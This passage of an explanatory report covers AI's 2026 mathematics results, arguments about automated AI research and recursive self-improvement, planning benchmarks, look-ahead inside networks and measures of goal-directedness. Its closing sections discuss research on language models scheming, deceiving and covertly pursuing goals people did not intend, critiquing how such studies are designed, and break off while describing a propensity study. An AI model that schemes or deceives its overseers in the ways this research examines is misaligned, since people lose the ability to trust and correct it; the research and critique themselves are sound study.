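News reports gave different sizes for the October release because they counted different things. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) counts 722 papers in 372 groups, one for each problem. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) describes the 372 as results that either resolve a problem or make substantial progress on it. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, break them down further, which gives these approximate totals:

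| | Number | Share of the 4,000 or so problems attempted |
|---|---|---|
| Problems with a published result | 372 | 9% |
| Solved completely | 234 | 6% |
| Solved in special cases | 100 | 2.5% |

Leech and colleagues report a success rate of 372 out of 4,000 (9.3%), but 6% is the better figure for complete solutions. Within four days of the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

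They very roughly estimate the computing cost of each result at $100 to $1,000. That leaves out the failures. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the cost per published result is

$$\frac{\text{cost per attempt}}{\text{success rate}} \approx \frac{\$100}{0.093} \ \text{to} \ \frac{\$1{,}000}{0.093}$$

or about $1,100 to $11,000. This is still very cheap compared with a mathematician's salary.

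One of the biggest results needed a different procedure, and presumably much more computing power. It concerns the zeros of the Riemann zeta function, which determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. The unsettled zeros all lie in a strip where a coordinate called the real part is between 0 and 1. Under the Riemann hypothesis, the real part of each is exactly 1/2. OpenAI's model proved that none has a real part above 7/8. By symmetry, none has a real part below 1/8 either, so the proof ruled out a quarter of the strip.

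In November, AI helped prove the full hypothesis. October's success rate therefore describes one model working through one list, and a problem it left unfinished could be solved within weeks.

### Which kinds of mathematics models do well

Gowers (2026) wrote *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* in August, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems. He found the results extraordinarily impressive but doubted that LLMs were better than people at every aspect of mathematics. If they were, he reasoned, their speed would have led to far more results.

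Gowers also noticed that nearly all of AI's most famous successes in mathematics were counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a claim about every object of its kind, but it can be hard to say which results count as one. Ivan Vinogradov proved that every odd number above some threshold is the sum of three primes. Formally, his threshold is a counterexample to the claim that no threshold works. Nobody would call the result a counterexample, because the hard part was proving something about every large odd number. Gowers suggests looking at which object in the statement makes the proof hard.

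Of the 372 results that came eight weeks later, in October, only 78, or 21%, were counterexamples by Leech and colleagues' count. Gowers was writing about the most famous problems, however, so the famous results of November are a better test of his observation. Some fit it, such as OpenAI's disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The conjecture said that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of a high-dimensional solid, as Gil Kalai explains in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. But other results show that the models can now do more than find counterexamples. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis establishes a claim about infinitely many zeros, and OpenAI also proved that no method can multiply two large n-by-n matrices in fewer than roughly n^2.25 steps.

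Somebody had already stated each of these problems. The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that there is very little evidence that current systems can ask powerful questions or find new fields of mathematics. In an open letter, leading mathematicians call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. In *The End of Mathematics*, Litt (2026) imagines a future in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and progress in the field stalls anyway, though he stresses that this isn't a prediction.

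### Why it helps to have a checker

A task is verifiable if there is a quick and reliable way to tell whether the result is right. Suppose a system finds a correct proof on 0.1% of its attempts and a computer rejects every incorrect one. If the attempts are independent, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

$$1-(1-0.001)^k$$

which is about 63% for 1,000 attempts and over 99.99% for 10,000. Without the checker, someone would have to find the one correct proof among 1,000 that all look convincing.

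When a checker can pick out the correct answers, a system can succeed through its best attempts, even if most of them fail. Someone who asks for a business plan gets one attempt and can't easily check it, so they depend much more on what the system can do every time. Checking also helps developers train models, because a program can reward correct answers millions of times without a person reading them.

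Mass guessing can't explain most of the October results, since a single agent usually produced each one. But the list gave OpenAI about 4,000 chances to succeed without having to solve any particular problem, whereas a hospital can't choose its patients this way.

The astrophysicist Adam Frank (2026) compares mathematics to chess in *What Does AI Solving Hard Math Problems Really Mean?* He argues that both have formal rules, so machines that apply rules step by step were always going to do well at them, whereas the other sciences depend on experiments in a messy physical world.

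The comparison with chess is misleading. A chess program can list every legal move, usually about 30. A mathematician has no such list, and no formula for scoring a half-finished proof as Shannon's scores chess positions. Computers have been able to apply the rules of logic since the 1950s, but that alone didn't bring them close to proving the Riemann hypothesis. Frank's point about experiments is better, because Lean can check a proof in far less time than researchers need to find out whether a drug works in people.

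### From mathematics to AI research

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, makes the most detailed case that the mathematical results predict something much broader. Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, would have put superintelligence at least the better part of a decade away earlier in the year. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. The argument has five steps:

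1. AI is already speeding up AI research.
2. Mathematics shows how fast AI improves at a task once its results are verifiable.
3. AI research is verifiable too.
4. It needs persistence and the combination of existing ideas more than it needs new theory.
5. Once AI does this research, progress will speed up and produce systems that are good at everything.

Patel's argument is more careful than the usual inference from skill to agency, because he doesn't think that a system which solves a Millennium problem must be good at other things. Patel (2026), *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, calls GPT-6 a "narrow intelligence" that can solve such problems but can't do his video editing. In this report's terms, GPT-6 is jagged rather than narrow, since it does many kinds of task. Patel infers only that AI will become good at AI research, which is another verifiable task. He expects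 generality to come later, from what that research produces.

The second step is well supported. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2025 they won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Ord's objection is weak here because, as Patel replies, AI solved a Millennium problem without being able to ask powerful questions.

For the fourth step, Patel argues that mathematicians and AI companies have opposite priorities. Mathematicians want understanding, so grinding through conjectures is of limited use to them, whereas AI companies want methods that work, whether or not anyone understands why. His example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Patel cites an AI researcher who argues that people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas. This is plausible for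 the transformer, but a discovery looks more like a combination of known ideas after someone has made it.

The third step is the most doubtful. A reader, Cindy Wu, objected that most of the work is finding a measure that a system can't improve by cheating. Patel answers that good measures already exist. One is pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text. Others are how quickly a system masters an unfamiliar video game and whether one trained only on texts from before 1700 could work out general relativity. He also describes a study he paid for, which found that better training data explained more of the progress in pretraining since 2019 than better network designs did. The data improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text, which machine learning researchers can produce without expertise in other fields.

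That is a reasonable answer for pretraining, but it doesn't cover choosing what to study or deciding to abandon an approach that isn't working.

### Two research projects without a checker

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) accept in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that AI might automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and they cite an experiment as evidence.

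In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an AI agent. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from what a model for tabular data can handle. The answers weren't online, which ruled out contamination. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and web access. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

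They rejected both, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1. The agents had done all the engineering. They had reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and run hundreds of experiments, much as other agents completed large software projects in 2026. The agents' first hypotheses resembled the authors' own, but the agents dropped them after small, weak tests. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents spent less than half their budgets for model use.

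The agents could also ask other AI systems to review their drafts. These systems pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found, and the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again.

Before the experiment, twelve of the collaborators, who study AI agents for a living, predicted the results. They gave the agents a median 30% chance of a score of "weak accept" or better. Nine of the eleven who predicted how the agents would fail expected them to get stuck in technical errors, which didn't happen.

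The rejections seem sound because scores of 1 and 2 aren't close to the acceptance threshold, even though conference reviewing is so inconsistent that a second committee would reject about half of accepted papers. But two papers is a very small sample, and the original authors knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. There was also no human comparison. The original authors had spent months on their questions, and a good researcher with only six days might have been rejected too.

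The experiment used Claude Opus 4.8, with a similar result from GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the questions, and both models are now out of date. It measured performance at only one time, so it can show a gap but not whether the gap is growing. The AI reviews might help to close the gap, because developers could use them as a checker in training if they can reliably tell good research from bad. Both papers were bad, so it is unclear whether the reviewers recognised this or would have rejected any paper.

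### AI research inside the companies

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. But the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people still supervised the work. It also measures who does the work rather than how fast the company progresses. Patel cites a figure from OpenAI that doesn't measure the speed of progress either. In one summer, the tenth of researchers who used coding agents most went from about $1,000 of use a day to over $7,000.

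METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the pace directly. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent 11 weeks examining company data and interviewing about 15 employees. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI assistance accounted for about 80% of the increase, or about 0.8 times the old pace.

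METR's estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the reasoning. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away, but a range that starts at 1.1 is compatible with very different extrapolations.

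The speed-up could also be explained by a one-time gain from training models to reason, without any help from AI agents. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a page of running notes begun in 2024 that now covers METR's assessment, compares the companies' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's rate of progress doubled in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length and coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025. Anthropic may have had the same gain as OpenAI a year later, in which case its pace should now stay roughly constant.

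Google DeepMind's experience supports the sceptics, at least up to October. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* reports that the company found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. In late November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at the company, said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. His remark is weaker evidence than a measured trend, but both statements could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need increasing help from AI just to keep a steady pace.

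### What the fall in pretraining loss shows

Pretraining loss is Patel's best example of a verifiable measure, and in November OpenAI published its own record of it. The usual formula for a text of n pieces is

$$L = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\ln p_t$$

where p_t is the probability that the model gave to the piece that actually came next. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed OpenAI's figures for 13 models, all measured on the same sample of the company's code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. By the formula above, the typical probability of the correct next piece rises by about 2% a year at the earlier rate and about 17% a year at the later one.

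The timing has a more ordinary explanation, even though this looks like what Patel's argument predicts. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had reportedly struggled to scale up pretraining for two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed a problem, applied a backlog of mostly human research and then caught up on computing power. That would produce a sudden fall in loss, which should slow once the backlog runs out.

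Lower loss also doesn't translate directly into broader ability. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that broad capability indices, including Epoch AI's, show no matching break in their trend. METR tentatively attributes this to differences in how well models use longer answers. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, also notes that pretraining loss leaves out the later stage of training in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. This is a problem for Patel's third step. If a verifiable measure can improve seven times as fast without a similar change in general performance, a system that improves the measure isn't necessarily making AI more general at the same rate.

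The indices may be missing something. METR evaluators Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Results that would settle the disagreement

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, takes AI's progress seriously but expects a longer wait than Patel does. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo, the other guest, puts the chance above 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, and he doubts that AI systems could keep speeding up their own improvement for long without more computing power and data.

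Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two questions that are easy to run together here: whether AI will soon automate AI research, and whether progress will then accelerate. Suppose the first round of automated research improves AI by g points on some scale, and each later round produces r times the gain of the one before. If r is less than 1, the total gain can never exceed

$$g + rg + r^2g + \dots = \frac{g}{1-r}$$

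With g at 10 points and r at 0.5, the limit is 20 points, however many rounds there are. AI could therefore take over the research entirely and still produce only a modest burst of progress. If r is 1 or more, the formula has no limit. Davidson thinks the METR assessment is strong evidence of earlier automation and moderate evidence of acceleration afterwards.

Patel's case would gain most if a late-2026 model wrote a paper that passed Kirgis and colleagues' test. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, and they could learn more from it by giving a human researcher the same question and six days to work on it. Patel's case would also be stronger if the general capability indices rose clearly and kept rising after OpenAI's backlog of research ran out, or if Google DeepMind progressed faster than the earlier pace it has already measured.

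The gap between mathematical and research ability would look real if newer models kept solving harder mathematics while their research papers got the same low scores. To show that the gap is growing, evaluators would need at least two rounds of testing in which the same models take both tests. A return to steady progress at Anthropic would favour nostalgebraist's explanation over METR's.

Erdil also expects that by 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that same year. Erdil will have been closer if robots are folding laundry by then and people are still choosing the research questions at AI companies.

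## Planning and goals read into skilled behaviour

An AI system could do well on nearly every kind of test and still have no aim beyond the question in front of it. The third premise of the skill-to-agency inference overlooks this possibility, because it assumes that the abilities behind an impressive result include planning and goals. People who accept it often treat four different things as one:

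| What a system does | Example | Evidence that would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes good moves | A network picks a strong chess move at once | Good results |
| Searches within a fixed problem | Deep Blue compares lines of play under rules that never change | Signs that later moves affect the present choice |
| Plans in an open setting | A person organises a wedding | Success when nobody lists the possible steps and some of them go wrong |
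| Holds a goal across settings | A person who wants to be rich pursues money at work, at cards and in marriage | One aim predicts behaviour in tasks that otherwise have little in common |

General agency requires planning in open settings. Holding a goal across settings is more demanding, and it is usually what people mean when they say a system has aims of its own. Deep Blue did not plan in open settings or hold a goal across settings.

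### The intentional stance

The two DeepMind remarks about AlphaGo that Mitchell collected are easy to put in engineering terms. Hassabis contrasted AlphaGo's "goal" of beating the best players with merely mimicking them. After training AlphaGo on human games, its developers trained it further by rewarding wins, so the "goal" was the result they rewarded. Silver said that AlphaGo "thought" it would win only near the end of a match. That "thought" was its value network's numerical estimate of its chance of winning. Both the reward and the estimate concerned only games of Go.

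In 1971 the philosopher Daniel Dennett used the term "intentional systems" for things whose behaviour people can explain or predict by ascribing mental states to them (*Towards a Theory of AI Personhood*, 2025). Taking the intentional stance towards a machine means treating it as if it had beliefs and desires, and predicting that it will do whatever would satisfy those desires if the beliefs were true. This works even when nobody can follow the machine's calculations. A chess program examines millions of positions, but anyone who knows the rules can predict that it will capture an undefended queen, because it "wants" to win and "knows" what a queen is worth.

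Assuming that AlphaGo wants to win helps predict its moves because its developers built it to choose winning ones. That doesn't show whether the goal extends beyond Go. Suppose one observer thinks AlphaGo wants to win at Go, and another thinks it wants to win at everything. They predict the same moves, so by Bayes' rule no number of games can favour one view over the other. They disagree only about what AlphaGo would do outside Go, but it can only place a stone, pass or resign.

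Predicting a program's moves by assuming it has goals and knowledge sometimes fails even within a game. Someone who assumed that KataGo wanted to win and knew the rules would expect it to rescue its ring of stones in time, but it did not. Assuming goals can also lead people to look for a purpose that isn't there, as Kasparov's team reportedly did after Deep Blue's stray rook move.

Philosophers disagree about what the stance implies. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if ascribing agency to a system is useful, and perhaps indispensable, for explaining it, this is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. The second view seems reasonable, but it supports ascribing only as much agency as the explanation needs,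 which for AlphaGo's games is a goal about Go.

### Planning when the words change

Computer scientists use "planning" for finding a series of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. In the standard version, a situation s is a set of facts, such as "the hand is empty". Each action a has preconditions, facts that it adds and facts that it deletes. If the preconditions all hold, the action changes the situation to

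$$s' = (s \setminus \text{del}(a)) \cup \text{add}(a)$$

A plan is valid if every action is allowed at the point where it occurs and the goal is met at the end. A program can therefore check any plan, however the planner found it.

*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on planning problems. In the best-known type, Blocksworld, a hand moves coloured blocks one at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. In one puzzle, the red block is on the blue one and the yellow block is on the orange one. The goal is to put the orange block on the red one. GPT-4 solved it, but began with two needless steps, taking the red block off the blue one and putting it on the table.

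A language model has read a great deal about stacking things, so it might solve such puzzles from familiar phrases. To test this, the researchers disguised the puzzles by changing the names and nothing else. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), "pick up" becomes "attack", "unstack" becomes "feast", and an empty hand becomes "harmony". Here is the shortest solution to the example in both versions, with the colours left in place to make it easier to follow:

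| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Unstack yellow from orange | Feast yellow from orange |
| Put down yellow | Succumb yellow |
| Pick up orange | Attack orange |
| Stack orange on red | Overcome orange from red |

The prompt explains the rules for each strange verb, so a solver has everything it needs. A classical planner, a program written to search for plans, treats names as labels and does equally well on both versions. An earlier paper with the same main title traces the idea behind Mystery Blocksworld to a "Mystery" domain by Drew McDermott, the critic who wanted programmers to do the same kind of renaming in their programs, changing "UNDERSTAND" to "G0034".

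Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, compared several generations of models on 600 puzzles with three to five blocks. These scores are for prompts without a worked example:

| Model | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 35% | 0.2% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 63% | 0.8% | not reported |
| o1-preview (2024) | 98% | 53% | 37% |

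When the researchers gave GPT-4 a dictionary for turning the Mystery names back into ordinary ones, its score rose only to 10%. GPT-4 was good at translation, so it evidently had trouble combining translation with planning.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, was the first to do fairly well on the disguised puzzles. But it solved only 24% of a set of puzzles that each needed at least 20 steps. Given 100 puzzles with impossible goals, it identified 27 as impossible and wrote a full plan for 54. A classical planner called Fast Downward solved all 600 of the original puzzles in about a quarter of a second each.

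Later models have nearly mastered the original test. Google's Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four PlanBench tasks, including Mystery Blocksworld, according to *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). But GPT-4.1, a 2025 model without o1's training in reasoning, fell from 92% to 18% on a similar set of puzzles when the names were changed, according to *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (2026).

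Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, wrote 360 new and much harder problems of eight types. Some had hundreds of blocks and needed more than 1,000 steps.

| System | Solved with ordinary names | Solved with random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (a classical planner) | 234 | 234 |

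Gemini 3.1 Pro and the planner are best treated as tied. Gemini solved four more transport problems when the names were random than when they were real, so chance alone can move its score by several problems. The planner also had only one processor core and half an hour per problem, while language models need far more computing power.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it often recognised four of the eight problem types, such as the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, despite the random names. This might have let it use solutions it had seen in training. But with the random names, it solved seven fewer problems among the types it recognised and seven fewer among the types it didn't, so recognition can't explain much of its success.

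These results refute the claim that language models can't plan, at least in the sense computer scientists use. They are much weaker evidence for the third premise. Scorpion Maidu solves about as many of these problems, and nobody thinks it has goals of its own. The person who writes each problem supplies the goal, lists every possible action and guarantees that each one will work, so the problems test search within a fixed problem.

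PlanBench's replanning test comes slightly closer to an open setting, because something unexpected happens partway through the plan, such as the held block landing on top of another. GPT-4 found a new plan in 48% of cases, compared with 34% when planning from scratch. But the prompt described the change and the rules stayed the same, whereas someone organising a wedding has to notice without being told that the caterer hasn't replied.

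Planning also lags behind other reasoning in some recent models. *MindTopo* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles, with separate reasoning and planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra averaged 60% on reasoning and 50% on planning, and Claude Haiku 5.5 averaged 20% and 5%. The planning tasks may have been harder, but that wouldn't explain why the drop was much larger for some models than for others. Skill at reasoning about a puzzle is therefore an unreliable guide to skill at planning in it.

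### Look-ahead inside networks

Much of a language model's planning takes place in the text it writes before answering. In *From Pixels to BFS* (2026), GPT-5.5 solved 15% of a set of mazes without reasoning and 92% when allowed to reason briefly. This raises the question of whether a network can look ahead without writing anything down.

Jenner and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a free program similar in design to AlphaZero. They examined the network without the search that normally checks the moves it suggests. Such a network could choose a move by recognising patterns that usually call for it, or by calculating where the next few moves lead.

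The researchers used activation patching on tactical puzzles with a single best line of play. They ran the network on a position, then replaced some of its internal numbers with numbers from a different run. If the network's choice of move changed, those numbers had mattered. Replacing the numbers for squares where pieces would land later in the winning line had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. This effect is hard to explain unless the network uses information about future moves.

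Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the same network could process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also seemed to process several lines of play. Its look-ahead varied greatly with the position.

Anthropic reported similar evidence from a language model in 2025. When Claude 3.5 Haiku completed a rhyming couplet, its network represented possible last words before it wrote the second line. In one example, researchers suppressed the representation of "rabbit", and the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

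These experiments are better evidence of planning than a strong move or a neat rhyme, because the researchers changed the network's internal state and saw the output change with it. They count against the idea that such systems only react to surface patterns. But the plans the researchers found cover a few chess moves or a single line of verse. Jenner and colleagues warn that chess may favour look-ahead to an unusual degree and that their results don't allow immediate conclusions about language models.

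Finding look-ahead in a network also isn't enough to predict how the network will behave. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined "forgotten" puzzles, where Leela's network finds the right move early in its processing and then discards it, and concluded that the look-ahead still works but other learned preferences override it. An evaluator who found the look-ahead and expected the network to play the right move would be wrong on these puzzles.

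### Cicero's tactics and its messages

The board game Diplomacy seems to require goals in a way that chess doesn't. Seven players, each controlling a European power before the First World War, negotiate in private and then reveal their orders at the same time, so they need allies whom they can't fully trust. In 2022 Meta introduced Cicero, a program that played the game in English. Over 40 online games it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of people who had played more than once.

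Cicero, an AI that plays the board game Diplomacy, used one program to predict the other players' orders and search for good orders of its own. A separate language model then wrote messages to fit those orders. Someone who read the friendly messages and then saw Cicero win might conclude that it had talked its rivals into helping it, but its design suggests that it won by choosing good moves.

*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) confirmed that Cicero could win most of its Diplomacy games, but found that it had not mastered communication and persuasion, at which people were still better. By the paper's standard, a player who had mastered Diplomacy would keep its words consistent with its actions, discuss alliances and strategy as well as the next move, and use conversation to persuade and deceive.

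Cicero's wins at Diplomacy are not strong evidence that it was persuasive, because its tactics were apparently good enough to win without persuasion. We can infer little from this about how persuasive the language models of 2026 are, since they are far more capable than the one in Cicero. The wins also don't show that Cicero had an aim outside the game. It chose its orders by a calculation about the board, and alliances were of no use to it after the game ended.

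### Turning the intentional stance into a number

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) defines a measure that makes the intentional stance precise. The measure is how much better an observer can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a particular goal than by assuming that it chooses at random.

For a single choice among n actions, let U(a) be how well action a serves the goal. The observer predicts each action with probability

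$$\pi_\beta(a) = \frac{e^{\beta U(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta U(b)}}$$

If β is 0, this is random choice. If β is very large, the system almost always takes the best action. The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy, which tells the observer to add no assumptions beyond how well the system does on average. The system's goal-directedness is the improvement over random guessing at the best value of β:

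$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\left[\log_2 \pi_\beta(a) - \log_2 \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

Here π is the system's actual behaviour. For a series of choices, the observer also has to count each action's later consequences and add up the improvements.

Suppose a robot chooses between two corridors, one of which has a charger. If it goes to the charger 80% of the time, its score for the goal "reach the charger" is

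$$0.8\log_2\frac{0.8}{0.5} + 0.2\log_2\frac{0.2}{0.5} \approx 0.28$$

A robot that always went to the charger would score 1, and one that went half the time would score 0.

The score depends on where the observer tests the robot. A robot that always turns left scores a perfect 1 if the charger is always on the left, because its habit happens to serve the goal. If the observer moves the charger at random, the same robot finds the charger half the time and scores 0. AlphaGo would score very high for the goal of winning at Go, but the measure would leave its behaviour in other settings undefined.

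### Whether models use the abilities they have

A measure based on results also mixes goals with skill. A weak chess player who tries hard makes many moves that don't help them win, and so looks less goal-directed than a bored grandmaster. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its relevant abilities:

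$$\text{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_\pi]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}]-\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

Random building produces towers averaging 15 cm, for example, and a model's abilities would allow 18 cm. If the model builds 17 cm, its goal-directedness is 2/3, because it achieves 2 cm of the possible 3 cm gain over random building. A clumsy model still scores 1 if it builds as high as its abilities allow.

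The researchers tested eight models in a version of Blocksworld where blocks have different heights. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure any block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10% of the block's height. For an 8 cm block, one measurement is typically off by 0.8 cm. Averaging n measurements reduces the error to

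$$\frac{0.8}{\sqrt{n}} \text{ cm}$$

so 16 measurements bring it down to 0.2 cm. A model that wanted the tallest tower would keep measuring until it was confident.

In other tasks, models had to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. Sometimes they also had to build the towers while one action in five went wrong at random and stray passages from Wikipedia interrupted them. To estimate each model's abilities, the researchers tested the parts of each task separately, then simulated how well the model would do on the full task if it performed each part as well as it had in those tests.

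Most models fell short of full goal-directedness, especially when they had to gather information. Every model measured blocks fewer times when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the only task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but it measured each one only once and built a poor tower. GPT-4o was almost perfect at building a specified tower but did no better than weaker builders on the larger task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to using all their abilities.

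Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers a little, though they remained well below what it could have built. Telling it that its answer didn't matter made the towers worse.

These results could have explanations other than laziness. Developers train models to give short answers and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block 16 times. Everitt and colleagues point out that people also weigh a task against background goals such as saving energy. A model might also be able to do each part of a task but be unable to coordinate the parts, although, judging by the logs, the models nearly always had the right general approach.

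The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, and in a similar order on a test of how persistently they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model, but every task involved blocks and the prompt always supplied the goal. Everitt and colleagues want to see hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They tested only models from April 2025 or earlier, and excluded models that reason at length because these often invented the environment's replies.

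Still, the experiment undermines the third premise. Models that could do each part of the job didn't always apply those abilities to the whole job, even when the prompt gave them both a goal and the means to pursue it.

### Scheming and ape language

It is harder to find out whether a system has goals that nobody gave it. AI safety researchers are especially interested in "scheming", which means covertly and strategically pursuing goals that conflict with what people intended. Several studies have reported signs of it in language models. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language.

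The ape sign-language projects began with striking successes. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. The gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs. The trainers lived closely with the animals, wrote down the most impressive episodes and rarely asked how often such combinations of signs would occur by chance.

Herb Terrace, who led the project with Nim Chimpsky, recorded every session. The recordings showed that Nim's trainers were unconsciously prompting him, an error already known from the horse Clever Hans. Nim's longest "sentence" was 16 signs that asked for an orange over and over without any grammar. He could simply have learned that signing a lot made food arrive sooner.

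Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, see similar weaknesses in the scheming research:

- It relies heavily on anecdotes.
- Many studies have no hypothesis or adequate control condition.
- Researchers haven't agreed on what would count as scheming.
- They describe results in terms of what models want, know or pretend, without enough evidence for such language.

An example about dessert illustrates the need for controls. Suppose a prompt tells a model to recommend one dessert but also mentions that another is better. If the model sometimes recommends the first and sometimes the second, nobody is alarmed. Some reports of scheming also involve two conflicting instructions, but set them in a more frightening story. Repeating the experiment with a harmless story would show whether the model was protecting itself or responding inconsistently to a confusing prompt.

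A model has the capability to deceive if it can do so when told to, and the propensity to deceive if it tends to do so without being told. Evidence of the capability is not evidence of the propensity.

Researchers whose work the paper criticises have accepted much of this, particularly the need for controls when measuring propensity, but they object that a single example can still be informative. If a company claims that its model always follows certain rules, one violation refutes the claim, however contrived the situation. This is a fair defence of experiments that look for failures, but it doesn't justify conclusions about how often failures occur.

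The sharper dispute is about language. Critics of the paper reply that deception is by definition an attempt to make someone believe what the deceiver does not, so nobody can study it without ascribing beliefs. They also use the actor comparison to support their own side. If a model usually plays one character, the helpful assistant, that character's apparent desires help predict what the model will do, whatever is true of the underlying network. This is the intentional stance again. The reply is convincing to the extent that the character stays the same across settings, which experiments can measure.

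Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, suggest a way to test whether behaviour reflects a goal, borrowed from research on animals. A dog whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, then plays in the garden. It might be trying to mislead its owner, or it might have learned only that whining opens the door. If it whines just the same when the owner is plainly sceptical, the simpler explanation looks better. Evaluators can similarly change what a model has reason to believe and see whether its behaviour changes as the supposed goal requires.

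### A larger experiment on strategic behaviour

Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) ran such tests in *Propensity Inference*. The study came from the same institute as the ape comparison and addressed several of its criticisms. They registered their plan in advance and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 language models in 11 simulated workplaces. In each workplace, a model had a chance to do something people would disapprove of.

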